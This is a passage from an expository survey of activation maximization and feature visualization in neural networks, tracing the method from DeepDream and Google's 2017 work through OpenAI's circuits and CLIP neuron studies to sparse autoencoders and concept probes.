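Greater realism can also make the search less effective. In the primary visual cortex, where many neurons respond to simple edges, all ten searches with the Freiburg generator significantly raised the firing rate, but none of the ten with BigGAN did. In the inferotemporal cortex, the two generators succeeded about equally often (67 and 65 out of 106). In artificial networks, the Freiburg generator reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer tested, including the class units.

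### Images for regions of the human brain

Researchers have also used generators, and more recently diffusion models, to picture what different parts of the human brain respond to. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used neither. They started with functional MRI data from people who had watched film clips. Functional MRI measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. They ran the same clips through Inception V3, an image classifier, and fitted a weighted sum of its activations to predict each voxel's response. They could then treat each voxel as an extra output unit and apply activation maximization to it, starting from noise and changing the image directly.

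Images for voxels in an early visual area had high-contrast patches in the part of the image to which those voxels were known to respond. Images for areas that respond to faces had eyes and mouths, and those for areas that respond to scenes had something like buildings and streets. No generator could have supplied these features, though the classifier's training may have influenced how they looked.

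The researchers then computed images for five whole regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. In both people, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to those made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other. In another experiment, they made images from the predicted responses of four people and showed them to four others. Three regions responded significantly more to their own images. The images are therefore at least partly specific to their regions, much as the Montreal group had found for artificial units. But the experiments compared synthetic images only with one another, so they do not establish whether any image excites its region more than a good photograph would.

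## From DeepDream to feature visualization at Google, 2015 to 2019

Google researchers took up activation maximization in 2015, and within two years they could make clear pictures of what hidden units detect without using a generator. Their first results became better known as art. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post published in June 2015, the same month as the Deep Visualization Toolbox, showed photographs in which clouds had turned into birds, dogs and a "Pig-Snail". Its title refers to Inception, also called GoogLeNet, the network that won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet contest. Alexander Mordvintsev had joined Google in Zurich to work on a team that kept spam and pornography out of search results, according to The MIT Press Reader's *DeepDream*.

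### Amplifying a whole layer

Activation maximization begins with the choice of a unit. For the new pictures, the researchers chose only a photograph and a layer, then changed the photograph to strengthen whatever the layer had already detected in it. Two weeks later they released the code, as Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) announced in *DeepDream*, and the method took that name. Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a copy of the code, shows that it maximizes the norm of the layer's activations. This has the same effect as raising

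Σ a(i)², with the sum running over all units *i* in the layer.

The derivative of a(i)² is 2a(i), so each unit influences the image in proportion to its current activation. If a cloud produces an activation of 5 in a unit that responds to birds and 1 in a unit that responds to fish, the bird unit has five times the weight in the next step. That step makes the cloud more like a bird, which raises the bird unit's activation and its influence, and after many steps the cloud contains a detailed bird. Activation maximization for the fish unit would have adjusted the same cloud to look more like a fish, regardless of the bird unit's activation.

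The lower layers added strokes and simple ornaments to a photograph, and the higher layers added whole objects. The objects also depended on the photograph. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. Animals appeared in the clouds because the network had learned mostly from pictures of animals.

Such a picture shows little about any single unit, because hundreds of channels contribute to it. Mordvintsev and colleagues reasonably wrote that it gives "a qualitative sense of the level of abstraction" in a layer. Their claim that a picture started from random noise is purely the result of the network is less accurate, because their code also affects what appears. It shifts the image by a random amount before each step, evens out the size of the steps and works at several scales.

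### Dumbbells with arms

The 2015 post also describes ordinary activation maximization for classes. To picture "banana", the researchers started from noise and adjusted the image to raise the network's response to that class. This worked poorly until they added a prior that makes neighbouring pixels similar, as they usually are in photographs. At this point the post credits related academic work through four numbered links, but it doesn't name the researchers behind that work or describe what each contributed.

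The pictures for "dumbbell" showed muscular arms holding the weights. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm, and that pictures like these could help people correct such faults in training. The arms are good evidence of what the network had learned, because a prior that only makes neighbouring pixels alike could not have produced them. A generator trained on photographs might have added arms even if the network did not associate them with dumbbells.

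But the pictures show only that an arm raises the dumbbell score, and the network might still recognize a dumbbell without an arm. Testing the network on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor, and of arms without dumbbells, would have shown how much it relied on arms. The post does not report such a test.

### What to maximize

Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert returned to single units in *Feature Visualization*, which appeared in the online journal *Distill* in November 2017. They applied the method to GoogLeNet and published a picture of every channel. They treated the quantity to maximize as a choice that depends on what the researcher wants to know:

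| Objective | What the search raises | What the picture is for |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One activation, at one position | A feature at one place in the image |
| Channel | A channel's activations at all positions | The feature the channel detects |
| Layer | The squares of all activations in a layer | Whatever the layer responds to, as in DeepDream |
| Class score | A class's output before the softmax | Evidence for the class |
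| Class probability | A class's output after the softmax | The class compared with all the others |

They used the channel objective for most of their pictures. The follow-up article *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains that this objective tends to fill the image with copies of one pattern because units all over the image contribute to the total. A repeated pattern therefore doesn't show that the channel responds to repetition.

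Maximizing a class's raw score gave better-looking pictures than maximizing its probability, as the Oxford group had also found. The usual explanation is that a search can raise a class's probability by suppressing the other classes. Olah and colleagues thought the softmax, which converts scores to probabilities, might simply be hard to optimize through. They tried a logarithmic form of the objective that should have been easier to optimize, but it did no better than the raw probability. This is some evidence against the idea that the pictures were poor because a small probability shrinks the gradient.

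Their main argument for computing images rather than collecting photographs was that optimization separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. Because optimization does not depend on a fixed collection, it also lets a researcher ask how an image would have to change to excite a second unit as well, or follow a feature as it develops during training. However, they acknowledged that a collection of photographs can show what excites a unit slightly or moderately, while optimization usually gives one extreme example.

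### Where the checkerboards come from

Without a prior, activation maximization still produced fine-grained, meaningless texture. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (2016), Odena, Dumoulin and Olah had already traced part of this texture to the way filters overlap.

When a filter with three weights of 1 moves along a long row of pixels two at a time, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each belong to two of these windows, but pixel 4 belongs to only one. The gradient of the summed outputs therefore alternates between 2 and 1 along the row, whatever the image shows. In two dimensions the unevenness multiplies, so some pixels have a gradient four times as large as others nearby, and following this gradient produces a checkerboard pattern.

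The overlap is uneven whenever the filter's width is not a multiple of its stride. In AlexNet's first layer, which has filters 11 pixels wide and a stride of 4, some pixels away from the borders belong to nine windows and others to only four. A width that is a multiple of the stride makes the overlap even, but networks often still learn weights that produce a similar uneven pattern.

Max pooling adds a less regular texture. It sends each block's gradient to the position of the block's maximum, which can be anywhere in the block, so the result is scattered dots instead of a neat grid. Odena and colleagues believed this explained the disorderly part of the noise in DeepDream images.

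Their best evidence came from networks that generate images. These networks enlarge a small grid of activations with the same operation that backpropagation uses in a convolutional layer, which is also the filtering step of the New York deconvnet. They produced checkerboards even before training, when their weights were random. When the researchers instead enlarged the grid by copying neighbouring values and then applied an ordinary convolution, the checkerboards disappeared, both before and after training. The architecture alone can therefore produce the pattern, but these experiments do not show that it produces all the fine texture in a trained classifier's gradient.

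### Three families of regularization

*Feature Visualization* ranks priors from weakest to strongest. With no prior, the search produces adversarial patterns. The strongest prior limits the researcher to existing photographs, which look natural but reintroduce misleading coincidences such as the bird on the branch. Three families of methods fall between these extremes.

Frequency penalties, such as total variation and the toolbox group's blurring, directly suppress fine texture but also weaken real edges. A bilateral filter, which Tyka tried in 2016, smooths the image while largely preserving edges.

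Transformation robustness means changing the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive the change can build up. In the row of pixels above, the gradient was 2, 1, 2, 1. If the computer shifts the image by one pixel before the next step, the same pixels receive 1, 2, 1, 2. After both steps, each pixel has received a total of 3, and the checkerboard has cancelled out. The gradient for a pattern that the channel detects mostly moves with the image, so it keeps accumulating. Odena and colleagues compared DeepDream pictures made with and without the shifts, and the pictures made without them had severe artifacts.

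For the 2017 pictures, the computer made these changes at every step:

1. Add a border of 16 pixels.
2. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels.
3. Enlarge or shrink it by up to 5%.
4. Rotate it by up to 5 degrees.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Cut off the border.

This is also a prior, because it assumes that a unit still responds to what it detects after a small shift or rotation. That assumption is safe for most objects in photographs, and unlike blurring, this prior allows sharp edges.

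Learned priors, such as the generators of 2016, give the most realistic pictures. Olah and colleagues were wary of them because people may not be able to tell which parts of a picture came from the prior and which from the network under study. A strong enough model of photographs also makes the search resemble a search through real photographs, which can mislead by including things that only happen to appear alongside what the unit detects. Olah and colleagues made their own pictures without a generator, so that everything in them would be there because it made the unit respond.

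### Changing the direction of steepest ascent

The 2017 article's biggest technical contribution, according to its own notes, was probably preconditioning, which means describing the image with different numbers before taking the gradient. The search works as follows:

1. Store the image as its Fourier transform, meaning the strength and position of each wave from broad to fine, instead of as pixels.
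2. Scale the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy. In photographs broad waves are much stronger than fine ones, so a change of 1 in a stored number now means a large change in a broad wave or a small change in a fine one.
3. Replace red, green and blue with three mixtures of them that vary independently in the training photographs. (In photographs the three colours usually rise and fall together.)
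4. Convert the stored numbers into pixels, apply the random transformations, and run the image through the network.
5. Carry the gradient back to the stored numbers, change them by a small step, and repeat from step 4.

A two-pixel image shows why this matters. Any such image is an even part, which is a multiple of (1, 1), plus an alternating part, which is a multiple of (1, −1). If the gradient is (3, −1), which equals 1 · (1, 1) + 2 · (1, −1), an ordinary gradient step of size 0.1 adds 0.1 · (1, 1) and 0.2 · (1, −1). The alternating part, which is the finer pattern, therefore grows twice as fast as the even part.

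If even parts are three times as strong as alternating parts in photographs, we can build that ratio into the image by writing it as 3u · (1, 1) + v · (1, −1). The gradient is then 3 × (3 − 1) = 6 for *u* and 3 + 1 = 4 for *v*. A step of 0.1 raises *u* by 0.6 and *v* by 0.4, which adds 1.8 of the even part to the image and 0.4 of the alternating part, so the broad pattern now grows 4.5 times as fast as the fine one.

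In general, if **x** = A**z**, where **z** holds the stored numbers and the matrix A turns them into pixels, a step in **z** changes the image by

ε · A · Aᵀ · ∂a/∂**x**

instead of ε · ∂a/∂**x**. The direction of steepest ascent is different, but the peaks are not. Every image can still occur, each one has the same activation as before, and an image that no small change can improve in one description cannot be improved in the other. What can change is which peak the search reaches from a given start. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* compares this to enlarging the basin around some solutions and shrinking it around others.

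Olah and colleagues could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. The pictures kept improving with many more steps, which suggests that an ordinary search is slow and had not finished. But preconditioning reduced fine texture even with every other regularizer turned off. The difference hardly matters when interpreting the pictures, because the searches stopped after 2,560 steps, which favours patterns that grow quickly. The colour mixtures also come from photographs, so natural-looking colours are weak evidence about what a unit detects, even though the network can override those mixtures.

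The choice of description can also show which parts of an image matter, which an ordinary picture does not. The 2018 article gives each pixel an opacity between 0 and 1 and places the image on a new random background at every step. The search maximizes the activation multiplied by one minus the average opacity. A fully opaque image with an activation of 10 scores 0, while one with an activation of 8 and an average opacity of 0.25 scores 6. Parts that hardly affect the unit become transparent. The toolbox group had pursued the same aim in 2015 by blanking out the pixels that contributed least.

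### Several pictures of one channel

Even a clear picture may show only one of the things that activate a channel. The 2017 article therefore describes computing several images together, with a diversity term that favors images that differ from each other.

The term needs a measure of difference that ignores where things are, or the search could satisfy it by moving the same pattern around. Olah and colleagues took one from research on artistic style. For each image, and for every pair of channels *i* and *j* in a layer, the computer calculates

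G(i, j) = Σ a(i) · a(j), with the sum running over all positions.

This number is large when the two channels are active in the same places, wherever those places are. If one channel responds to fur and another to eyes, an image with furry faces has a large value for that pair, and an image of fur alone has a value near zero. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their complete tables. The search lowers this similarity while raising the channel's activation in every image.

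A single picture of what a channel detects can be misleading. One channel's picture, made without the diversity term, had two eyes and downward-curving edges, and looked like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs that excited the channel also suggested that it detected this texture. They included one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

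For another channel, the diverse pictures showed several types of ball. For a third, they showed cats, foxes and cars. No single picture could have described this third channel, which is a polysemantic neuron. Olah and colleagues concluded that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

They also combined units. Adding a channel for "black and white" to one for mosaics gave a black-and-white mosaic. Random mixtures of units often seemed interpretable too, though less often than single units. This fits the counts by Bau and colleagues better than the earlier claim that random mixtures and single units are equally interpretable. The researchers hand-picked the random mixtures they printed and didn't report how often mixtures or single units were interpretable.

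The diversity term can add unrelated details, such as stray eyes, just to make the pictures differ, and it does not necessarily separate things as people would. The pictures of balls, for example, did not clearly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. An odd detail in one of these pictures therefore needs to be checked against photographs, as the researchers did for the fur.

### What Google took over and what it added

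The basic search came from Montreal, and the 2017 article credits Erhan and colleagues with the core idea.

Researchers at Oxford contributed the total variation penalty and the use of class scores taken before the softmax. Mahendran and Vedaldi had also treated activation maximization and inverting a layer as two cases of one problem, finding a natural-looking image whose activations have some chosen property. Google's set of objectives extends that approach.

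The Cornell and Wyoming researchers had introduced blurring, the use of different starting images to show the different features a unit detects, and the generator as a prior. The article credits all three to Nguyen and colleagues. But its reference list omits the 2015 toolbox paper by Yosinski and colleagues, which Google's next article cites.

Google added the objective for a whole layer, the random transformations, preconditioning and the diversity term, though some of these had close predecessors. In 2015, Audun Øygard blurred the gradient instead of the image. In 2016, Mordvintsev evened out the gradient's frequencies and found that this greatly improved pictures of units. Chris Olah then recognized this as a change in how the image is described, which led to the Fourier version. In 2015, Wei and colleagues had looked for variety within a class by grouping the activations of training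 images.

Researchers did not change how they judged the pictures. Olah and colleagues wrote that the preconditioned pictures "seem a lot better" and develop faster, but that a really fair comparison is hard because each method has its own settings. They gave no measurement of how well the pictures predict what else will excite a unit.

### From single channels to whole layers

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) used the pictures to label a network's activations on a particular photograph. At each position, their display lists the most active units with a picture of each, so a reader sees a floppy ear instead of "neuron 538" (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018, Google's announcement). To estimate a unit's effect on a class, the researchers multiplied its activation by the gradient of the class score. A unit with an activation of 4 and a gradient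 of 0.5 contributes about 2 points. They found that floppy-ear detectors raised the score for "Labrador retriever". Hundreds of channels are too many to inspect, so they also used matrix factorization to combine channels that were active together into a few groups. The display can be no more reliable than its labels, and the researchers admitted that many units in GoogLeNet have no clean meaning. They had chosen that network because its units seemed unusually meaningful, so the display may work less well on others. The estimates also cannot show how one feature is built from others, which OpenAI researchers later studied through the weights.

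In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) extended the pictures from one photograph to a million. They took a layer's activations at one random position in each photograph, placed similar sets of activations close together on a flat map, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the activations and computed an image that produces similar ones. The atlas thus shows combinations of units that activate together in photographs, though averaging over a badly chosen grid can hide a feature. In the part of the atlas for "great white shark", the group noticed something like a baseball and suspected that the network was confusing red stitching with a shark's teeth and gums. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top label changed to "great white shark". They then tried ten such patches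 on 1,000 photographs each, which changed the label to the intended class in about two of every five photographs, or about half with the best corner and size. These tests on real photographs confirmed a good part of what people had inferred from the synthetic images, although the group tested only one network and noted that not every pair of classes reveals such a patch.

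## Circuits research at OpenAI, from 2020

A picture of a unit shows something that excites it, but not how the network computes the response. The weights contain that information, but each weight is only a number that connects two numbered units. In 2020, a group at OpenAI began publishing a series of articles that use the pictures to label units, so that people can interpret the weights between them. The group included Schubert and Olah, who had developed feature visualization at Google. Olah had begun trying to explain units by their weights in 2018. The group continued to study GoogLeNet, under its other name, InceptionV1.

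### Reading the weights of a car detector

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, based the research on three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Features are the basic elements of a network. A feature is a direction, meaning a weighted mixture of the units in one layer, and often a single unit will do.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study and understand these too.
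3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

One of the OpenAI circuits ends in a unit that responds to cars. The layer below has a channel for wheels and another for car windows. Each connects to the car unit through a small grid of weights, one for each position in the patch that the car unit covers. The grids show that wheels excite the car unit at the bottom of the patch and windows excite it at the top.

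Suppose a car unit's weights for a wheel are 2 at the bottom and −1 at the top, and its weights for a window are the reverse. If an image produces an activation of 3 for a wheel at the bottom and 3 for a window at the top, the car unit receives 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12. If the car is upside down, the unit receives (−1) × 3 + (−1) × 3 = −6, which the ReLU turns into zero. Without the pictures, a reader could see the grids of weights but would not know that they describe a car.

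The interpretation depends on accurate labels. If the "wheel" channel responds to any dark circle, the circuit detects something broader than cars. The grids can also be approximate, because many connections in GoogLeNet pass through an intermediate step with fewer channels, and the group multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring the ReLU in between. But a claim about a circuit is easier to refute than a claim about a picture, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when a weight changes.

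Examining the weights can also correct a misleading impression from a picture. Olah and colleagues traced a detector for dog heads in any pose through four layers and found separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and a later unit responds to either. The network therefore keeps track of how the parts of a head fit together, at least in the layers below the detector, although the impossible geometry of the detector's synthetic images might suggest otherwise.

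The group acknowledged that its evidence for the third claim was anecdotal. It had found curve detectors in GoogLeNet, AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, along with units that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other. Both are simple features from early layers. There was already some evidence against the claim for higher layers, since Li and colleagues had found in 2015 that most fifth-layer channels in one AlexNet-type network had no close counterpart in another.

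### Seven arguments for curve detectors

The group chose curve detectors for its most thorough study because many researchers doubted that units beyond the first layer have clear meanings. Curves are only slightly more complex than the edges everyone accepted, and they are easy to draw. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, examined ten units in layer 3b, each of which responds to curves at a different orientation. *Zoom In* lists seven arguments that these units really detect curves:

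| Evidence | Finding | Role of synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | The search produces curves every time, even with the diversity term | The whole argument |
| Photographs | The strongest responses are to curves at the expected orientation | They define that orientation |
| Drawn curves | Units respond near one orientation, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners | None |
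| Tuning | As a photograph turns, one unit's response fades and the next unit's rises | None |
| Weights from earlier units | Positive weights from simpler curve detectors lie along a curve | They label the earlier units |
| Weights to later units | Units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as expected | They label the later units |
| Hand-built replacement | Hand-set weights give similar responses | None in the comparison |

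The synthetic images are evidence of what causes a unit to activate, because the search adds only what raises the activation. However, they show the unit at its most active. Cammarata and colleagues pointed out that a unit could behave quite differently at ordinary levels of activation, so they studied one of the ten curve detectors, 3b:379, across its whole range of activations.

Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves at an opposing orientation. These categories matched different levels of activation well, and the strongest activations reliably came from curves. But strong activations are very rare. The unit is active for only 11% of image patches, usually weakly, and many of the patches that activate it weakly had not been labelled as curves.

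The group therefore weighted each image by its activation. If a unit's activation is 10 for each of 90 images and 300 for each of another ten, those ten supply 3,000 of the total 3,900, or 77%. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the activity of 3b:379. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

To find such curves, the group multiplied the activation of each unit in the layer below by its weight to 3b:379, then computed an image that excites that mixture of units. These images often showed a curve that was hard to see in the photograph. But the weights also lie along a curve, so some of the curve in the image may come from them. This makes the 45% harder to explain away than the group suggested.

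The drawn curves are better evidence, because many of the photographs that most excite 3b:379 show clocks. A plain drawing of a curve can raise the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above the average, so it does not need a clock. The response hardly depends on the curve's colour or on whether the shape is filled in. But an angle also excites the unit somewhat if one of its sides lines up with the preferred curve, and the response grows as the corner becomes rounder. Some barely perceptible changes to a drawing also shift the activation by several standard deviations.

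For the last argument, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a small network in *Curve Circuits*, setting its weights by hand based on what they had learned from GoogLeNet. Its curve units responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, over a range of sizes and orientations. This shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves, but the original units may also do something else. *Zoom In* mentions many smaller weights whose role the group did not understand.

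The case that these units detect curves would still be strong without the synthetic images, because the drawings also test cause and effect. The images added a detail that nobody had thought to draw, a weak preference for short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the spokes of a wheel. They also saved a great deal of time. The group expected to spend a week on the curve detectors and spent months, but said it had understood the basics at first glance. It considered a synthetic image and a set of top-activating photographs strong evidence for most units, so most labels in a circuit rest on only those two of the seven arguments.

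### Units with several meanings

Some units can't be described with a single label. GoogLeNet channel 4e:55, whose visualizations had shown cats, foxes and cars in 2017, became the standard example of such a polysemantic neuron. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Top-activating photographs can show that a unit responds to both cats and cars, but not whether it detects something they share. A cat's eyes might look like headlights, for example, in which case the unit would have only one meaning. The synthetic images made this unlikely because they contained a coherent cat's head with whiskers, furry legs, and a car's shiny metal and corners, rather than a shape halfway between a cat and a car. The method works well here because the photographs and synthetic images make up for each other's weaknesses.

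Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight which of them matter.

Olah and colleagues found a clue to why such units exist by following the car circuit one layer further. There, the car detector's output spreads over several units that mainly detect dogs, and no unit is dedicated to cars. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so the mixture cannot simply be a failure to tell them apart.

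The group called this superposition and suggested that it saves units. A layer with *n* units can have only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can usually distinguish them by the pattern across several units. One circuit is weak evidence for such a general explanation, but it gave researchers a reason to look for features in mixtures of units.

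### Microscope and the neurons of CLIP

To check claims about circuits, other researchers needed to see the same units. In 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a website with pictures of every unit in the significant layers of eight or nine vision networks (the announcement gives both numbers). Making all the pictures takes hundreds of hours on graphics processors. Each unit has its own web address, so a reader who doubts that unit 4c:447 detects cars by combining a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237) can look up all three in seconds. Besides synthetic images, the site has the photographs that activate each unit most strongly and plots of responses to drawn shapes (InfoQ, 2020).

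OpenAI researchers next studied CLIP, a model trained to match images from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described units near the top of its image network that respond to an idea in several forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, to drawings of him, to spiders and to the written word "spider". The researchers examined a sample of 50 units and judged 76% of them interpretable, 18% polysemantic but with recognizable parts, and 6% unexplained. Because the sample was so small, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

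A unit like this is hard to picture, because an ordinary search either mixes its different forms together or shows only one. Goh therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the search towards a chosen theme, such as faces, text or architecture:

1. Collect images that fit the theme and train a simple classifier to tell them from other images, using the activations of a lower layer. This gives each lower unit a weight *w*(i) for the theme.
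2. Search for the image that maximizes

a(**x**) + Σ w(i) · g(i) · ∂a/∂g(i), with the sum running over all lower units *i*,

where *a* is the chosen unit's activation and g(i) is the activation of a lower unit.

The last factor, the gradient, limits the theme to things that affect the chosen unit. Suppose two lower units, one for eyes and one for beards, each have an activation of 4 and a weight of 1 for the theme "face". If the gradient is 0.5 for eyes and zero for beards, eyes add 2 to the sum and beards add nothing. Without the gradient, both would add 4. Goh and colleagues tried the formula without the gradient and got much worse pictures.

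The researcher still chooses the theme, which acts as a prior. A picture made with the face theme shows which kind of face activates the unit most, but not that the unit responds more strongly to faces than to text. The group also found it hard to get feature visualization to work at all on the largest CLIP models, and nobody has explained why.

As with the curve detectors, the researchers looked beyond the strongest responses. They labelled about 650 images that activated one unit to different degrees. More than 90% of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to Donald Trump, but the unit also responded, more weakly, to associates such as Mike Pence. A synthetic image generated to maximize the unit's response would not have shown these associations.

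The group also used some of its labels to make predictions it could test. It searched for units that seemed sensitive to particular text, then wrote that text across 1,000 photographs. The word "trash" changed the output of a classifier built on CLIP to "waste container" for 95.4% of the photographs. "Meow" changed it to "Siamese cat" for 46.5%, and dollar signs changed it to "piggy bank" for 36.4%. These tests confirm that the response to text affects the classification, but they don't show how much the synthetic images, rather than the other evidence, helped the group find the words.

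OpenAI could not find units for everything CLIP had learned. The model often recognizes photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco unit, or an obvious combination of units for "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP represents San Francisco as a direction across many units, or in some more complicated way.

### The turn to language models

Activation maximization is much harder to use on language models, because text can't change in small steps the way a pixel can go from 0.50 to 0.51. A word can only be replaced with a different word. A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, and a computer can calculate the gradient with respect to those numbers. But a step along the gradient usually produces a list that doesn't match any word.

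One alternative is to try different words and keep the changes that help. Goh and colleagues used this method on CLIP's text side to search for the caption that best matches a given image unit. For a unit that responds to shocked faces, one result was "omg! ftheshockedcofphie". The meaning is recognizable, but nobody would write such a caption. The researchers also selected the examples they printed. Like the fine texture in unconstrained synthetic images, the nonsense raises the score without looking like anything in the training data.

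Researchers who study language models have therefore relied mainly on the passages that activate a unit most strongly, the textual equivalent of top-activating photographs. These passages are also easier to process than images. Another language model can summarize them as a label, whereas vision had no equivalent automatic procedure, according to *Beyond Interpretability* (2025).

Passages do not solve the problem of polysemantic neurons, so researchers also replaced the units with features learned by sparse autoencoders. These use the same principle as the 2012 cat network but take a trained model's activations as input instead of pixels. In both, a penalty on activity keeps most features at or near zero, so a few features have to account for each input.

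Suppose cats give three units the activations (5, 5, 0) and cars give them (5, 0, 5). The first unit is polysemantic because it responds to both. An autoencoder can learn one feature for the pattern (1, 1, 0) and another for (1, 0, 1), so that each feature has a single meaning. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites studies from 2019 to 2024 that found interpretable features in language models this way, and applies the same approach to vision transformers.

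Researchers also brought the approach back to GoogLeNet. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses drawn curves to compare learned features with the original curve units. To study exactly the same network, the researchers had to correct a widely used copy in which small differences in one type of layer significantly changed the network's behaviour. Pictures made with an uncorrected copy may therefore not describe the original units. A 2025 study of the same network, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, concludes that understanding the whole network will take more work, perhaps with automatic labelling.

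### Pictures of learned features and concepts

Researchers need to label learned features just as they do units. A learned feature is a function of the activations, so they can compute its gradient and maximize it in the same way. The basic method has hardly changed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the 2009 formula for units and channels.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer before the class scores of a ResNet-18, which sorts photographs into ten classes. For one feature, a search from random noise produced round shapes and then the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Flovik then tested the features by changing the network's weights. To suppress a feature, the method multiplies each weight into the class scores by

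max(0, 1 − α · |c|),

where *c* is the feature's contribution to the corresponding activation and α is the strength of the change. If *c* is 0.5, setting α to 1 halves the weight and setting it to 2 removes it. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced the network's accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on the other classes.

This is good evidence that the feature matters for recognizing churches. It is weaker evidence that the details of the feature's picture are accurate, since the edit would have the same effect whether the feature responded to steeples or to stone walls. Most of the strongest features also corresponded to a single class, so their pictures may add little to the pictures of the class units. A feature that Flovik labelled "tower" is more informative. He chose the label from its top-activating photographs, which showed churches and old, column-shaped petrol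 pumps. Suppressing the feature reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, apparently because the network can recognize them by other features.

Top-activating images can be misleading in vision transformers. Each patch of the image exchanges information with all the others, so the patch where a feature is most active may not be the one that causes the activity. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced activations back to the patches responsible. One feature seemed to detect open mouths but also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better label. Inserting the traced patches into images restored or suppressed the feature's activation more effectively than inserting the patches where it was most active.

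Researchers can also begin with a concept and look for its direction. To find a direction for "car", for example, they train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate images with cars from images without them by their activations. The probe's weights give the direction. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke used activation maximization to check what such directions represent in a ResNet-50. They searched for images whose activations point in the same direction as the probe's weights, applying random transformations like those Google introduced in 2017. The pictures for "car" contained roads and vegetation as well as parts of cars.

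To see how much a probe relies on such surroundings, the researchers collected images without cars that the first probe had misclassified as containing cars, and trained a second probe to detect them. Its training data included no correctly labelled cars. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way still averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real concept, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions found by the two kinds of probe were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62. When the researchers subtracted the part of the "car" direction that it shared with the second probe's direction, the roads and vegetation became much less prominent in the picture.

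Here the synthetic images revealed an error that the accuracy figures had not, and the second probe and the top-activating photographs were consistent with them. But the synthetic images did not reveal every error. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mapped which parts of real photographs contributed to the probes' answers and found that many probes for "building" relied on the upper corners, possibly to detect sky. They noted that other visualization methods do not easily reveal this.

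## How the images were judged, and what tests with people found

The table lists the standard each group used to judge its pictures, and any test it ran whose result did not depend on how the pictures looked.

| Case | Who judged the pictures | Standard | Test that did not depend on looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 2009 | The researchers | Sharp patterns, similar from different starts | Activation of other units by each picture |
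| Stanford and Google, 2012 | The researchers | Likeness to a face, cat or body | Accuracy of the unit on labelled images |
| New York, 2013 | The researchers | Clarity | Covering parts of photographs; error rate after the redesign |
| Oxford, 2013–2015 | The researchers, and 13 people for the strength of the prior | Recognizable content | Mismatch in activations, for reconstructions |
| Fooling images, 2014 | The researchers | Whether people can recognize anything | Labels from a second network |
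| Toolbox, 2015 | The researchers | Recognizable objects | Live tests of units with a webcam |
| Generators, 2016 | The researchers | Realistic, recognizable objects | Labels from a separate classifier |
| Google, 2017–2019 | The researchers | Clear, natural-looking features | Patches pasted onto photographs |
| OpenAI, 2020–2021 | The researchers | Whether a label fits the unit | Drawn curves; words written over photographs |

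Most of the tests in the last column check a claim about a unit or a network, not what a person learns from the picture. The choices of Oxford's 13 viewers were also based on how the images looked.

Some researchers still judge their pictures only by eye. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* compares pictures from four networks and attributes the differences to the networks' designs. For instance, it links the diffuse look of its vision transformer pictures to the way the transformer combines information from the whole image. Nguyen and colleagues had warned against such comparisons in their 2019 survey.

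### Readable pictures and accurate ones

The argument for visual plausibility is that the picture is meant to show a person what a unit detects. People can't interpret a high-frequency pattern, so it doesn't serve that purpose, even if it excites the unit more than any photograph does.

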